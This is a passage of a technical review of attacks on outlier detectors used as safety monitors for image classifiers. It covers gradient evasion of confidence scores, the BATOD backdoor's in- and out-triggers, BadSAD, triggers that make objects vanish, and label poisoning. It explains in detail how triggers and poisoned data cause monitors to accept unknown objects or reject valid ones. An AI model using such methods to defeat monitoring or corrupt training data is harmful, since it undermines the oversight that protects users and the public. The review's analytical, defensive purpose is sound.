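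Judging by errors also has drawbacks. It requires correct labels for the test images and, if the aim is to measure harm, a decision about which errors matter. Guérin and colleagues' experiments treat every wrong label as equally bad. A test set of mostly familiar images might contain too few new objects to show how the monitor handles them. Guérin and colleagues recommend including outliers in the test and scoring the monitor on errors, which seems the best compromise.

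### Measuring the dependence

Complete independence may not be desirable. Ferreira and colleagues call it a double-edged sword, because a monitor that examines only the input image is easier to develop separately but can't identify where a particular network is weak. The best monitor would be especially sensitive to the images the classifier gets wrong. Its failures would depend on the classifier's, but this would reduce the hazard because the monitor would be less likely to fail when the classifier does.

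One can therefore reasonably reply that partial dependence is acceptable as long as the developer measures it and uses the measured value in the safety case. Knight and Leveson similarly thought that an N-version system might still be reliable enough if engineers used more versions and calculated its reliability with a model that allows for coincident errors.

To measure the dependence, a developer collects outliers like those the system will meet and runs the whole system on them with the detector's rejections switched off. Engineers or a simulator determine which outputs would have caused harm. The developer then switches the rejections on and counts how many of these harmful cases the detector misses. The strength of the dependence is the detector's miss rate on harmful cases divided by its miss rate on all outliers. This ratio would be 1 if the detector and the classifier failed independently.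 In the first table, the detector missed 30% of harmful cases (120 of 400) and 15% of all outliers, so the ratio is 2. The developer should also calculate the rates separately for conditions such as fog, darkness or a different scanner, because the overall figure depends on how common each condition is.

The sample has to be large enough to estimate the miss rate precisely. With 120 misses in 400 cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 25% to 35%. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 5%, a developer would need 59 harmful cases with no misses. If 40% of outliers are harmful, the developer would have to test about 150 outliers to get that many. For a limit of 1%, the developer would need 299 harmful cases, or about 750 outliers. Samples of this size are manageable for a laboratory test.

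Collecting the right outliers is harder. Logs of rejected images don't include the misses, because the detector accepted those images. People would also have to check a random sample of accepted images. At the rates in the first example, 100,000 randomly chosen images would contain only about 40 harmful outliers. Assembling a collection deliberately takes less work, but the collection contains only the kinds of outliers its creators thought of.

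The result also applies only to the system the developer tested. Guerin and colleagues, who proposed the measures of safety gain and availability cost, warn that the same monitor may perform differently with another model or in another setting. Findings by Krumpl and colleagues suggest that even retraining the same network requires a new measurement.

Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, a NASA study, that experiments can't justify an assumption of independence when the required failure rate is extremely low. A developer could still use the upper limit P(outlier) × P(miss | outlier), which holds without independence but usually gives a much higher hazard rate. Both that limit and the measured ratio apply to outliers that occur by chance, not to those an attacker has prepared.

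## How poisoned training data changes the outlier score

An attacker can change an image's outlier score without touching the training data. MSP is a differentiable function of the pixels, so anyone who has the network's weights can calculate how much the score would rise or fall if a pixel became slightly brighter. The attacker then adjusts every pixel in whichever direction moves the score the way they want. *Out-of-Distribution Data* (Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues, 2024) explains that this evasion attack differs from the usual attack on a classifier mainly because it follows the gradient of the outlier score instead of the gradient of the classification loss.

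Changes too small to notice can have a large effect because an image contains so many numbers. If no pixel value changes by more than ε, and g_i is the gradient of a logit with respect to pixel value i, the logit can change by about

ε · (|g_1| + |g_2| + … + |g_n|)

A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 pixel values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours). Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1 and the logit's gradients with respect to these values have an average size of 0.05. Changing one value by 8/255 then moves the logit by less than 0.002, but changing all of them by that amount in the right directions moves it by about 4.8, which is enough to turn a doubtful classification into a confident one.

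The attack works in both directions, as *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) illustrates with a mailbox and a stop sign. An attacker can alter a picture of the mailbox until the detector accepts it, and the classifier may then label it a stop sign. If the detector is instead made to reject an altered picture of a real stop sign, the car may not stop. Changing pixel values by at most 1/255 raised the false-positive rate of a CIFAR-10 network trained with outlier exposure by about 96 percentage points.

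Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, measured the two directions separately on CIFAR-10 networks. These are the AUROCs for MSP, averaged over six outlier sets:

| Largest change to any pixel value | Attacker alters the inliers | Attacker alters the outliers |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 68.4% | 57.8% |
| 4/255 | 48.7% | 25.1% |
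| 8/255 | 27.9% | 3.8% |

Without an attack, maximum softmax probability (MSP) reached an AUROC of about 88% to 91% in the comparison by Zhang and colleagues. An AUROC of 3.8% means that an altered outlier is scored as more familiar than an ordinary inlier in about 96% of pairs. The attackers in these tests knew the networks' weights, which an outsider often would not know.

An attacker who only wants a wrong label may defeat MSP by accident. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026), attacks on 14 classifiers raised the wrong class's probability so much that the altered images usually had a higher MSP than the originals. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (2021) describes an attack on the score alone. It makes correct predictions less confident and wrong ones more confident without changing any predicted label,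 so accuracy stays the same.

In all these cases, the network is exactly as its developers trained it, and the attacker has to find a change that works on it. Poisoning puts the weakness into the weights instead. The network learns to respond to a trigger, and the response carries over to images the attacker has never seen. It also lasts. If the developers retrain from scratch on the same poisoned data, the new network will probably learn the same response, whereas a pixel change calculated for the old network may no longer work. (Some poisoning needs no trigger at all: in *A Novel Latent-Class Attack and its Detection by Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2026), the attacker labels images of an unknown class as a known one.)

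### What an ordinary backdoor teaches the network

Suppose the attacker in a standard backdoor attack chooses "bird" as the target label. The poisoned images show cats and lorries but are labelled "bird", so the network can't predict the label from their content and learns to associate the trigger with "bird".

Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, showed how much a backdoor attack that uses correctly labelled images depends on those images being hard to classify without the trigger. When they put the trigger only on images of birds, the attack mostly failed. Even at a poisoning rate of 25%, it worked more than half the time for only one class. The network could already recognise a bird by its wings and beak, so the trigger was of little use in classifying these images.

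Researchers usually judge a backdoor by clean accuracy and attack success rate. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines clean accuracy as the accuracy on images without the trigger, and attack success rate as the share of images with the trigger that get the target label. Both measures use only images from the known classes.

An ordinary backdoor may hardly change the outlier score of a familiar image, because it moves the image from one known class to another, and the detector is meant to separate known classes from everything else. Suppose a classifier labels a photo of a cat "cat" with 98% probability, and the trigger makes it answer "bird" with 99% instead. The maximum softmax probability (MSP) has risen by only one percentage point. *Confidence Matters* (2022) found that a backdoor usually needs high confidence on the poisoned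 images to be effective, so this example is typical.

The trigger can still affect outliers as a side effect. In *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples*, Mirzaei, Ansari and colleagues (2025) added the triggers of several ordinary backdoors to outliers, including images of pure noise. The poisoned classifiers gave these images a much higher MSP than an unpoisoned classifier did. An ordinary backdoor might therefore let an unknown object past the detector.

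However, a trigger that makes the network more confident gives the attacker no good way to make a familiar image look strange. If a cat and a sofa both carry the trigger and the network classifies both as "bird" with 99% probability, the detector can't tell them apart, and its AUROC is about 50%. To push the AUROC well below 50%, the attacker needs a trigger that makes the network less confident, so that familiar images score as less familiar than the outliers.

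### The two kinds of trigger in BATOD

*Backdooring Outlier Detection Methods* (Taghavi and Mirzaei, 2024) describes BATOD, an attack that uses poisoned training data to change the outlier score. Taghavi and Mirzaei assume that the attacker has 10% of the clean training set and can alter any of it, but can't influence how the developer trains the network or see the finished network. This could happen if a company buys part of its data from a dishonest supplier, but 10% is a large share. In a set of 50,000 images, it would be 5,000, whereas Turner and colleagues poisoned only 100 out of 50,000 when they tested how easily a simple filter finds a standard backdoor.

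BATOD uses in-triggers to make outliers look like inliers and out-triggers to make inliers look like outliers.

The attacker needs outliers to teach the network an in-trigger, but the training set contains only known classes. Taghavi and Mirzaei therefore distort some of the inliers, for example by blurring or rotating them, and use these images as substitutes for outliers. A distorted cat is a questionable substitute for a sofa because it still shows a cat rather than a new kind of object. The attack works only if what the network learns from the distorted images also applies to real outliers.

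Each known class has its own in-trigger, so a distorted cat image gets the one for cats and keeps the label "cat". The distortion hides much of what would normally identify the animal, which makes the trigger a reliable clue to the correct label. Given what Turner and colleagues found about images that are hard to classify, this is probably why the network learns the trigger. The loss for such an image is −log p_cat, which is small only when p_cat is close to 1, so the network learns to raise the logit for "cat" when it detects the trigger. If it does the same when the trigger appears on a sofa, MSP rises and the detector accepts the sofa.

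The out-trigger is harder to teach because the training set has no label for "unsure". If the attacker added the trigger to cat images and kept the label "cat", the network would learn to associate the trigger with "cat", and MSP would go up. If the attacker changed all the labels to "dog", the result would be an ordinary backdoor. BATOD instead includes each triggered image once with every label. With ten classes, the same picture of a cat appears ten times, labeled as a cat, a dog, a ship and so on.

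### Why contradictory labels make the network unsure

Suppose there are K classes, and the network gives a triggered image the probabilities p_1 to p_K. A copy with label k has a cross-entropy loss of −log p_k. The copies are identical, so the network must give all of them the same probabilities. Their average loss is

L = −(log p_1 + log p_2 + … + log p_K) / K

A high probability for one class makes that copy's loss small, but it leaves little for the others, and their losses become large. The best compromise follows from a standard property of logarithms: the average of several logarithms is never greater than the logarithm of the average, and the two are equal only if all the numbers are the same. The probabilities add up to 1, so their average is 1/K. Therefore

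L ≥ −log(1/K) = log K

and the loss reaches this minimum only when every class has a probability of 1/K. For ten classes, the minimum is 2.30, with every probability at 0.1:

| Most probable class | Each of the other nine | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.991 | 0.001 | 6.22 |
| 0.91 | 0.01 | 4.15 |
| 0.55 | 0.05 | 2.76 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 2.30 |

*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) notes that softmax cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule, which means the best prediction matches the actual frequencies of the labels. Here every label occurs equally often, so the best prediction gives each label the same probability.

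We can also see how training gets there. The gradient of the average loss with respect to logit k is

∂L/∂z_k = p_k − 1/K

Training lowers a logit when its gradient is positive and raises it when its gradient is negative. If "cat" has a probability of 0.91 and each of the other nine classes has 0.01, the gradient is 0.81 for "cat" and −0.09 for each of the others. Training therefore lowers the logit for "cat" and raises the rest until all the probabilities are equal.

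L has the same formula as the term that the developer applies to known outliers in outlier exposure. BATOD's attacker gets this term applied to familiar images by choosing their labels, without controlling the loss function.

The derivation applies to the poisoned images in the training set and does not prove that a new cat with an out-trigger will get the same result. The training set also contains many ordinary cats labelled "cat", which the network must distinguish from the triggered ones, and the trigger is the obvious feature to use. If the network relies on it, the response should extend to new images. MSP would then fall towards 0.1 but probably not reach it, since training rarely finds the exact minimum. Developers also commonly crop and flip training images at random, so the copies may not remain identical.

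If all ten probabilities were exactly equal, the classifier could not single out the correct label. BATOD is meant to preserve that label, and in street scenes 79% of the labels on triggered images were still correct, compared with 91% on clean ones. In most cases, the rest of the image apparently still makes the correct class slightly more probable than the others.

Other attacks build in that lead. Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential Guardian*, describe an attack called Mirage, in which a model's owner deliberately makes it unsure about certain people. For example, a lender could avoid serving a group of applicants by claiming that the model is too uncertain to judge them. During training, the owner replaces the usual target for these cases with

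t_y = b + (1 − b)/K for the correct class y, and t_k = (1 − b)/K for every other class

With ten classes and b = 0.1, the model assigns 19% probability to the correct class and 9% to each of the others. It still predicts the correct label, but an MSP detector would almost certainly reject the input. *Uncertainty is Fragile* (2024) describes an attacker who makes language models respond to a trigger in a similar way. Both attackers control the training process, unlike BATOD's attacker.

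Taghavi and Mirzaei describe BATOD as the first backdoor attack on outlier detection, but the idea of using poisoned data to force a rejection is older. According to Rabanser and colleagues, Lorenz and colleagues showed in 2023 that poisoned data can cause many inputs to trigger a system's fallback.

### Both directions in a ten-class example

This example uses an invented classifier with the ten CIFAR-10 classes, which include cats and lorries but not sofas. To keep the arithmetic simple, every logit except the largest is 0. The outlier score is again 1 − MSP, with a threshold of 0.50.

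| Image | Largest logit | MSP | Outlier score | Detector's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 6.0 for "cat" | 0.98 | 0.02 | accept |
| Cat with an out-trigger | 0.7 for "cat" | 0.18 | 0.82 | reject |
| Sofa | 1.5 for "lorry" | 0.33 | 0.67 | reject |
| Sofa with the in-trigger for lorries | 7.0 for "lorry" | 0.99 | 0.01 | accept |

The detector classifies both images correctly without triggers and incorrectly with them, even though the classifier's labels stay the same. If all the cat and sofa images in a test were scored like these two, the AUROC would be 100% without triggers and 0% with them.

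The out-trigger alone reverses the ranking, because the triggered cat scores 0.82 and the ordinary sofa scores 0.67. The in-trigger alone lowers the sofa's score to 0.01, roughly level with the ordinary cat's 0.02, so small differences between images could determine which scores higher. Both scores are far below the threshold, so the in-trigger is enough for an attacker who only wants the detector to accept the sofa.

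Some of BATOD's effect could come from evasion instead of poisoning. Taghavi and Mirzaei derived the triggers from a substitute classifier, and image changes that cause errors in one network often cause errors in others. The triggers might therefore shift the scores of a network trained without any poisoned images. The paper doesn't report a test of the same triggers on an unpoisoned network, so it is unclear how much of the effect is due to poisoning.

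### One dataset corrupts both components

An MSP detector has no training of its own, so the attacker doesn't have to find or tamper with it. In the example, the in-trigger raises the logit for "lorry", which makes the classifier confident in the wrong label and the detector accept the input. The same change to the network causes both failures, so the poisoned dataset is their common cause.

The derivation doesn't cover every score that depends on the classifier. The probabilities are equal whenever the logits all share one value, and the loss is the same whatever that value is. In the ten-class example, the ordinary cat has an energy of −6.02. If the out-trigger makes all ten logits 0, the energy rises to −2.30, and an energy detector might reject the image. If it makes them all 5, MSP is still 0.1, but the energy is −7.30, so the image scores as more familiar than the ordinary cat.

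The effect on scores based on features is even harder to predict. Taghavi and Mirzaei report that the AUROC of ODIN, nearest-neighbour distance and a score based on Gaussian clusters of features also fell below 10% when the images carried triggers. The nearest-neighbour result is surprising because, if the stored training images include the poisoned ones, an image of a cat with an out-trigger should closely match some of them and be scored as familiar. Taghavi and Mirzaei don't specify which images they stored, but the result would make more sense if those images were clean.

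A detector with its own weights and training data would not learn the triggers from the classifier's dataset. An autoencoder trained on the same images as the classifier does not use the contradictory labels, but it could still learn to reconstruct the triggers and give them low outlier scores.

### Why tests on clean images look normal

Clean accuracy and clean AUROC use only images without triggers, so they do not measure how the network responds to a trigger. A network can have a perfect clean AUROC and an AUROC of 0% on triggered images, as in the example with the cats and sofas.

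The network must be able to learn the attacker's task without getting worse at its original one. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (2022) calls this an implicit assumption of backdoor attacks. Large networks usually have enough capacity for both tasks, and BATOD leaves 90% of the training data untouched, so plenty of ordinary examples remain. Mirzaei and colleagues found slightly lower accuracy in classifiers with backdoors than in clean ones. A developer with only the poisoned network couldn't make that comparison and might attribute a small drop to chance.

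Monitoring the deployed system may not help much either. If one image in 10,000 contains a trigger and the system gets all of those wrong, overall accuracy falls by at most 0.01 percentage points. The attacker can choose when to use the trigger, so a low average error rate is a poor measure of the risk at that moment.

*A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) explains that a network with an ordinary backdoor has low error on both the poisoned training set and clean test data, which makes the backdoor hard to notice from accuracy alone. BATOD's out-triggers, however, limit training accuracy, because copies of the same image carry ten different labels and a network can get at most one copy in ten right. If such copies made up 5% of the training data, training accuracy could not exceed 95.5% as long as the copies remained identical. A developer might notice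 this ceiling on a clean, simple dataset, but on a difficult one it would look like ordinary error.

The attack also becomes harder to hide as the number of classes grows. The attacker must repeat at least one image from each of the K classes with K labels, which takes K² poisoned examples. These make up half of the attacker's share in BATOD, so Taghavi and Mirzaei conclude that the attacker needs at least 2K² images. That is 200 images for ten classes but 80,000 for 200 classes. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes and 100,000 training images, the clean AUROC was only 39.1%, so an ordinary test would have exposed the problem. By the same rule, an attacker with a tenth of CIFAR-100 would have 5,000 images but need 20,000. The paper nevertheless reports a clean AUROC of about 90% on that dataset and does not explain the discrepancy.

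## What the poisoning experiments measured

The main experiment on poisoning an outlier detector tested BATOD, the attack that uses in-triggers and out-triggers. Taghavi and Mirzaei ran it on street scenes from Cityscapes, photographs of public figures from PubFig, and the small photographs of CIFAR-10. They also used brain scans from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), with healthy people as inliers and people with cognitive impairment as outliers. For each dataset, they trained a classifier on the poisoned data, then measured the detector's AUROC on test images with and without triggers.

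| Images | AUROC without triggers | AUROC with triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 84.1% | 2.3% |
| ADNI | 95.3% | 1.9% |
| PubFig | 97.9% | 2.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.3% | 7.3% |

Nothing in the middle column would alarm a developer. The CIFAR-10 figure is consistent with what Zhang and colleagues measured for MSP on ordinary networks, although the outliers in the two studies may not have been equally hard to detect.

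The AUROC of 2.3% in the last column means that the detector's ranking is almost completely reversed, which is worse than the roughly 50% that meaningless scores would give. The older backdoors that Taghavi and Mirzaei tried for comparison mostly left the AUROC nearer to chance. A developer who discovered the reversal could not fix it by inverting the score, because the AUROC on ordinary street scenes would then be 15.9%.

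Changing the score did not help either. With nearest-neighbour distance, the AUROC fell from 83.9% to 2.5%. This result is limited confirmation because that score uses the features of the same poisoned network, and it is little evidence of how a detector with its own weights would perform.

Taghavi and Mirzaei also tested seven repair methods, which try to remove a backdoor from a trained network. On Cityscapes, the AUROC with triggers was still only 9.2% to 15.8% afterwards, so the detector still ranked at least 84% of pairs in the wrong order. The exception was a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. Pruning some of its neurons raised the AUROC to about 50%, so the ranking was no longer reversed but was no better than chance.

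### Two triggers at once

In the tests behind the table, the inliers had out-triggers and the outliers had in-triggers, so the type of trigger revealed which group an image belonged to. A network could reach an AUROC of 0% by responding to the triggers alone.

Almost every image from a real road would be clean. An attacker might put an in-trigger on an obstacle so that the detector accepts it, or an out-trigger on a road user so that the detector rejects a correct label, but would seldom need both at once. The AUROC for a single trigger type is therefore more informative, but the published figures conflict. For the same trigger type used alone, the AUROC is 19.8% in one results table and 2.5% in another.

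How much this matters depends on what the attacker wants. AUROC doesn't show how many images cross the threshold, but a rough calculation can. Suppose that the outlier scores of each group follow a bell curve with the same spread, and that the threshold accepts 95% of clean inliers. The AUROC then depends only on d, the distance between the two averages in standard deviations:

AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

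Here Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point z standard deviations above its average. An AUROC of 84.1%, the clean figure for Cityscapes, puts the average outlier 1.41 standard deviations above the average inlier. The threshold is at 1.64. The rest of the table follows from moving one group and leaving the other where it was:

| AUROC | Outliers accepted, if only they carry triggers | Inliers rejected, if only they carry triggers |
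|---|---|---|
| 84.1% (no triggers) | 59% | 5% |
| 50% | 95% | 41% |
| 19.8% | 99.8% | 83% |
| 2.5% | over 99.9% | 99% |

The disagreement between 19.8% and 2.5% hardly matters if the attacker wants an obstacle accepted, because even at 50% the triggered outliers score like ordinary inliers and nearly all of them pass. It matters more if the attacker wants to force a rejection, since the detector would still accept about one triggered inlier in six at 19.8%, but fewer than one in 100 at 2.5%.

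By this calculation, the unattacked detector already accepts 59% of the outliers, so the attacker gains less from an in-trigger than the fall from 84.1% to 2.3% suggests. The older backdoors may also be more dangerous than an AUROC near 50% implies, because if the trigger makes every image seem familiar, the detector accepts nearly everything. Taghavi and Mirzaei are right that BATOD reverses the ranking more thoroughly, but an attacker who only wants to get an outlier past the detector doesn't need to reverse it.

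### How much of the effect comes from poisoning

Evasion may account for some of BATOD's effect, because Taghavi and Mirzaei optimised the triggers on a surrogate (a substitute classifier) and did not test them on a cleanly trained network. That test would be simple to run. If a clean Cityscapes network's AUROC stayed near 84% with the triggers present, the poisoned data would be responsible for almost the whole drop. If it fell to 10%, the poisoned data would have added very little.

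The evasion attacks that Stoica and colleagues tested produced similarly low figures, but those attackers knew the target network's weights, whereas BATOD's attacker knows only the surrogate's.

Some evidence suggests that attacks on one network's uncertainty don't always work on another. *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities* (2025) describes an attack on active learning, in which a developer lets a model choose the images that people should label next, usually those it is least sure about. The attacker crafts poisoned images that the model will be unsure about and therefore select for training. When the researchers tried the attack on models with a different architecture or a different random starting point, those models picked the poisoned images about as often as random selection would have. If BATOD's triggers transfer equally badly, most of their effect must come from poisoning. This is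 an argument by analogy, and testing the triggers once on a clean network would give better evidence.

The same question arises wherever the attacker optimises the trigger. Yu et al. (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks Against No-Reference Image Quality Assessment Models via a Scalable Trigger*, attack networks that estimate a picture's quality without a perfect copy to compare it with. Their triggers are universal adversarial perturbations, single patterns that shift a network's output on many different images. They chose these patterns because networks are already susceptible to them. They place the pattern in the picture's frequencies instead of its pixels so that it survives the cropping and other changes that developers make to training images. A clinic might use such a quality score to decide whether a photograph of an eye is good enough to grade, so an attack could make the clinic wrongly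 refuse or accept a patient's photograph without any outlier detector being involved.

### A tenth of the training data

In BATOD, the attacker controls 10% of the training set and poisons all of it. It is less surprising that the network learned the triggers when so much of the data was poisoned.

Much cruder poisoning can do harm at a similar level. *Poisoning object detection models for surface defect inspection* (2026) tested a network that finds flaws in steel. Mislabeling less than 12% of the training data could cause serious errors in the estimated size and severity of defects. Altering the images had little effect, even when more than half of the samples in a class were poisoned.

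The distinction between labels and images also matters for BATOD. In-trigger images keep their correct labels, but the out-triggers depend on contradictory labels that no honest labeller would produce. Somebody who can supply pictures to a carmaker but has no influence over the labels could therefore attempt only the in-trigger half of the attack. (For a safety layer, that is probably the worse half, since it lets unknown objects through.)

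A developer's method of choosing training images could increase the attacker's share of them. Suppose a company has a million unlabelled frames from its vehicles, and an attacker contributed 1,000 of them, or 0.1%. The company picks the 10,000 frames that its current model is least sure about. If all of the attacker's frames are among them, they make up 10% of the new training images, the share that BATOD assumes. If the attacker's surrogate poorly matches the company's model and the frames are picked no more often than chance, only about ten are included, and the share stays at 0.1%. *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities* suggests that the second outcome is more likely for an outsider.

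### Problems in the published record

BATOD also contains several figures that look like copying errors. In the vision transformer results, the row labelled CIFAR-10 repeats the CIFAR-100 row from the main results. Many of the classification accuracies also repeat AUROCs reported for CIFAR-100. Accuracy and AUROC measure different things, so this many matches are unlikely to be a coincidence.

These errors don't directly affect the four headline results, where the drops are too large to depend on a misplaced digit. But they weaken two secondary claims. One is that the classifier's labels stay accurate while the detector fails, which is part of what makes the attack hard to notice. The other concerns how well a vision transformer resists the attack.

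Replication would settle most of this, but no independent replication appears to have been published in the two years since Taghavi and Mirzaei posted their work in December 2024. Few researchers seem to be working on the problem. A survey by Abbasi and colleagues, published nine months after BATOD, sorts vision backdoors by the task they attack. Its categories include classification, object detection, segmentation, video and multimodal systems, but not outlier detection.

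I think the reversal is plausible, but it comes from one team and is reported carelessly in places, so I would not rely on any of the exact percentages.

### A backdoor in a separate detector

BATOD leaves open what happens to a detector that has its own weights. Cheng, Xu and Yuan (2024), in *BadSAD*, attacked one directly. Their target, DeepSAD, learns from images marked normal or abnormal and from a larger number of unmarked ones. Its network turns an image x into features φ(x), and the outlier score is the squared distance from c, the average position of the normal images:

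S(x) = ‖φ(x) − c‖²

Training pulls normal images towards c and pushes known abnormal ones away. The attacker wants the model to place any abnormal image close to c if it carries the trigger, a white square in each corner. To train the model to do this, the attacker adds the squares to some normal images and leaves their labels unchanged, so checking the labels would reveal no mistake.

According to Cheng, Xu and Yuan, poisoned images alone don't guarantee that the attack succeeds. The network may learn to associate white squares with normality but still place abnormal images so far from c that adding the squares can't bring them within the threshold. Suppose the detector rejects any image more than 10 units from c. If the trigger moves an image of a defective part from 100 units away to 50, the detector still rejects it, but if the trigger moves the image from 30 units away to 5, the detector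 accepts it.

The attacker therefore changes the training loss to keep abnormal images from drifting too far away. With x₊ for a normal image, x₋ for an abnormal one and x_p for a poisoned one, the added term is

L = max{cos(φ(x₊), φ(x₋)) − cos(φ(x₊), φ(x_p)) + m, 0}

The cosine is 1 when two sets of features point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. The loss is zero once the poisoned image's similarity to the normal image exceeds the abnormal image's by at least the margin m. After that, the term stops pushing abnormal images further out. Another term gathers the poisoned images into one tight cluster and the abnormal images into another, which strengthens the trigger and keeps stray abnormal images from crossing the threshold without the trigger.

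The tests used CIFAR-10 and two sets of small greyscale images, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing. In each test, one class counted as normal and all the others as abnormal. The training data contained 4,500 normal images and 500 abnormal ones. To measure the attack's success, the researchers added the trigger to 500 abnormal images and counted how many the detector accepted. They report that the attack worked on all three datasets.

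The design complements BATOD in two ways. It uses white squares that are not tuned to any network, which makes evasion a much less likely explanation, and it includes a detector trained on clean data for comparison. However, the attacker controls the whole training process, which is a far stronger assumption than holding a tenth of the data. The result applies to a company that buys a finished detector from a dishonest supplier. It doesn't show that a few bad images in an otherwise clean dataset could do the same.

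In *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods*, Iwamatsu, Ito and Aoki (2025) chose a similar target, the detector that stops people from fooling a face recognition system with a photograph of somebody else. Like an outlier detector, it decides whether an image should reach the recogniser, and poisoning can make it accept images it should reject.

### Making objects vanish

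An object detector usually discards any detection whose confidence falls below a threshold, so a trigger that lowers the confidence can make an object disappear from the output. Such a trigger is closely related to an out-trigger, and it would have the same consequence in a design like SMIRK's, where the car doesn't brake if the detection is discarded.

Raj and Arora (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Open Vocabulary Object Detectors via Multi-Modal Prompt Tuning*, attacked networks that look for whatever objects a user names, mainly Grounding DINO. In their scenario, a customer with a few hundred labelled pictures pays an outside firm to adapt the network. The firm leaves the original weights unchanged and trains only a small set of extra inputs, called prompts, together with a trigger patch. It starts with a large patch, which is easier to learn, and gradually shrinks it.

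Raj and Arora report high success rates both for making objects disappear and for changing their labels. The prompts also improved performance on clean pictures from the customer's task, which is what the customer had paid for. A customer who tested the adapted model would see that improvement, and one who compared the main weights with the published version would find no difference. This is a concern for anyone who hopes to use a foundation model as an independent detector, since the adaptation could be compromised even if the model is sound.

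Other work has produced backdoors that make a network miss every object in a scene. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) measures their effect by mean average precision, which is 1 when a network finds and labels every object correctly with no false detections. To build a set of test cases, the researchers trained backdoored networks with many kinds of trigger and kept only those that scored above 0.6 on clean images and below 0.05 with the trigger. They retained 18 networks for each type of attack. Because they discarded the failures, their results show how complete a successful backdoor can be, but not how often an attempt succeeds.

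*BadDet+* (2026) found that poisoned data alone fails in some cases against object detectors. Where the backdoor worked, the trigger's appearance made little difference. A blue square worked about as well as a green, red, yellow or multi-coloured one, although the multi-coloured square reduced one network's performance on clean images. An attacker may therefore not need a carefully optimised pattern like BATOD's.

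### Changing confidence and keeping the label

In the Mirage attack, a model's owner makes it falsely unsure about chosen people. Rabanser and colleagues prove that such tampering is always possible, because someone who can edit a network can add any non-negative amounts to its logits for inputs in a chosen region without changing its outputs for any other input. In the ten-class example, an image of a cat has a logit of 6.0 for "cat" and 0 for every other class. Adding 5.3 to each of the other nine logits lowers the top probability from 0.98 to 0.18, but the label is still "cat".

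The proof defines the region by limits on the values of selected inputs. For an image, these could be the pixels in one corner, making the region a trigger. Testing any number of images outside the region would reveal nothing. The construction is cumbersome, so Rabanser and colleagues used training to get a similar effect in their experiments. They made models unsure about people with a certain occupation in one dataset and about certain subclasses of CIFAR-100 in another, and report that uncertainty rose consistently while the models kept predicting well.

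Poisoning can also distort how certain a system appears when it gives a set of possible labels instead of a single one. *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning* (2024) considers an attacker who alters the training examples or the separate examples used to calibrate the sets. Removing labels from a set makes the system appear more certain than it should, much as an in-trigger does. If the attacker adds labels instead, the system appears less certain, and doctors at a hospital that sends them every ambiguous case would have more cases to read.

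### From stored images to a camera

Taghavi and Mirzaei added their triggers to stored images, so every pixel was exactly as intended. A sticker on a real object looks different depending on distance, angle and light. Studies reviewed by Abbasi and colleagues used sunglasses, stickers, T-shirts and Post-it notes as triggers and found them highly effective under many conditions, but sensitive to placement, viewpoint and image quality. *BadDet+* found that triggers added by software often transfer poorly to physical ones.

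This is less of an obstacle in medicine. A scan is already a file by the time the software receives it, so someone with access to the hospital's network could add the trigger digitally. The ADNI result is therefore closer to a practical attack than the Cityscapes result.

None of these studies reports an attack of this kind on a deployed vision system, and there appears to be no publicly known case. This is only moderately reassuring, because investigators could easily mistake a successful attack for an ordinary failure. After a crash, they might find a frame that the monitor had wrongly accepted, just as Tesla's monitor missed sun glare and fog. To recognise an attack, they would have to suspect a sticker in the picture, show that it changes the monitor's score on other images, and find the same pattern in the training data.

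## Poisoning without a trigger, through wrong labels and contaminated outlier data

An attacker who uses a trigger has to put it in front of the camera for each attack. Poisoning without a trigger changes how a system responds to ordinary objects, so the attacker has nothing more to do after training. But the fault appears whenever one of those objects does, which gives the developer more chances to notice it.

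### Teaching an unknown class as a known one

Suppose an attacker adds photographs of sofas to the training set of a ten-class classifier and labels them all "lorry". The classifier learns to give sofas a high "lorry" probability, so an MSP detector accepts new photographs of sofas.

Yang, Miller and Kesidis call this a latent-class attack in *A Novel Latent-Class Attack and its Detection by Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, and suggest that it could defeat an access-control system. To test it, they chose one CIFAR-10 class as the unknown class and labeled all its training images as another class. They repeated this for every ordered pair of classes, producing 90 poisoned networks, and did the same with ten classes from Tiny ImageNet.

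| Images | Unknown-class images given the target label | Accuracy on known classes | Accuracy of clean networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.4% | 93.0% | 93.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet, ten classes | 77.2% | 72.6% | 74.0% |

A clean nine-class network also has to give these images one of its labels. Averaged over all pairs, it would pick the target label one time in nine, or 11%, so the poison made a very large difference.

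The attack used a lot of poisoned data, though. Each CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 training images, so the relabelled images made up a tenth of the training set and half of the images with the target label. A developer who checked ten random images with that label would miss the problem only about once in 1,000 tries. If there were only 50 sofas among 5,000 real lorries, a check of 100 random images would miss them all about 37% of the time. However, Yang, Miller and Kesidis did not test smaller amounts, so it is unclear whether 50 would be enough for the attack to work.

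They also measured only the labels, not an outlier score. MSP very probably rises as well, because the training loss rewards a high probability for "lorry" on every sofa picture. Nearest-neighbour distance is also vulnerable. With k at 50, the setting used for CIFAR-10, a new sofa picture will get a low outlier score if the stored images include 50 similar ones.

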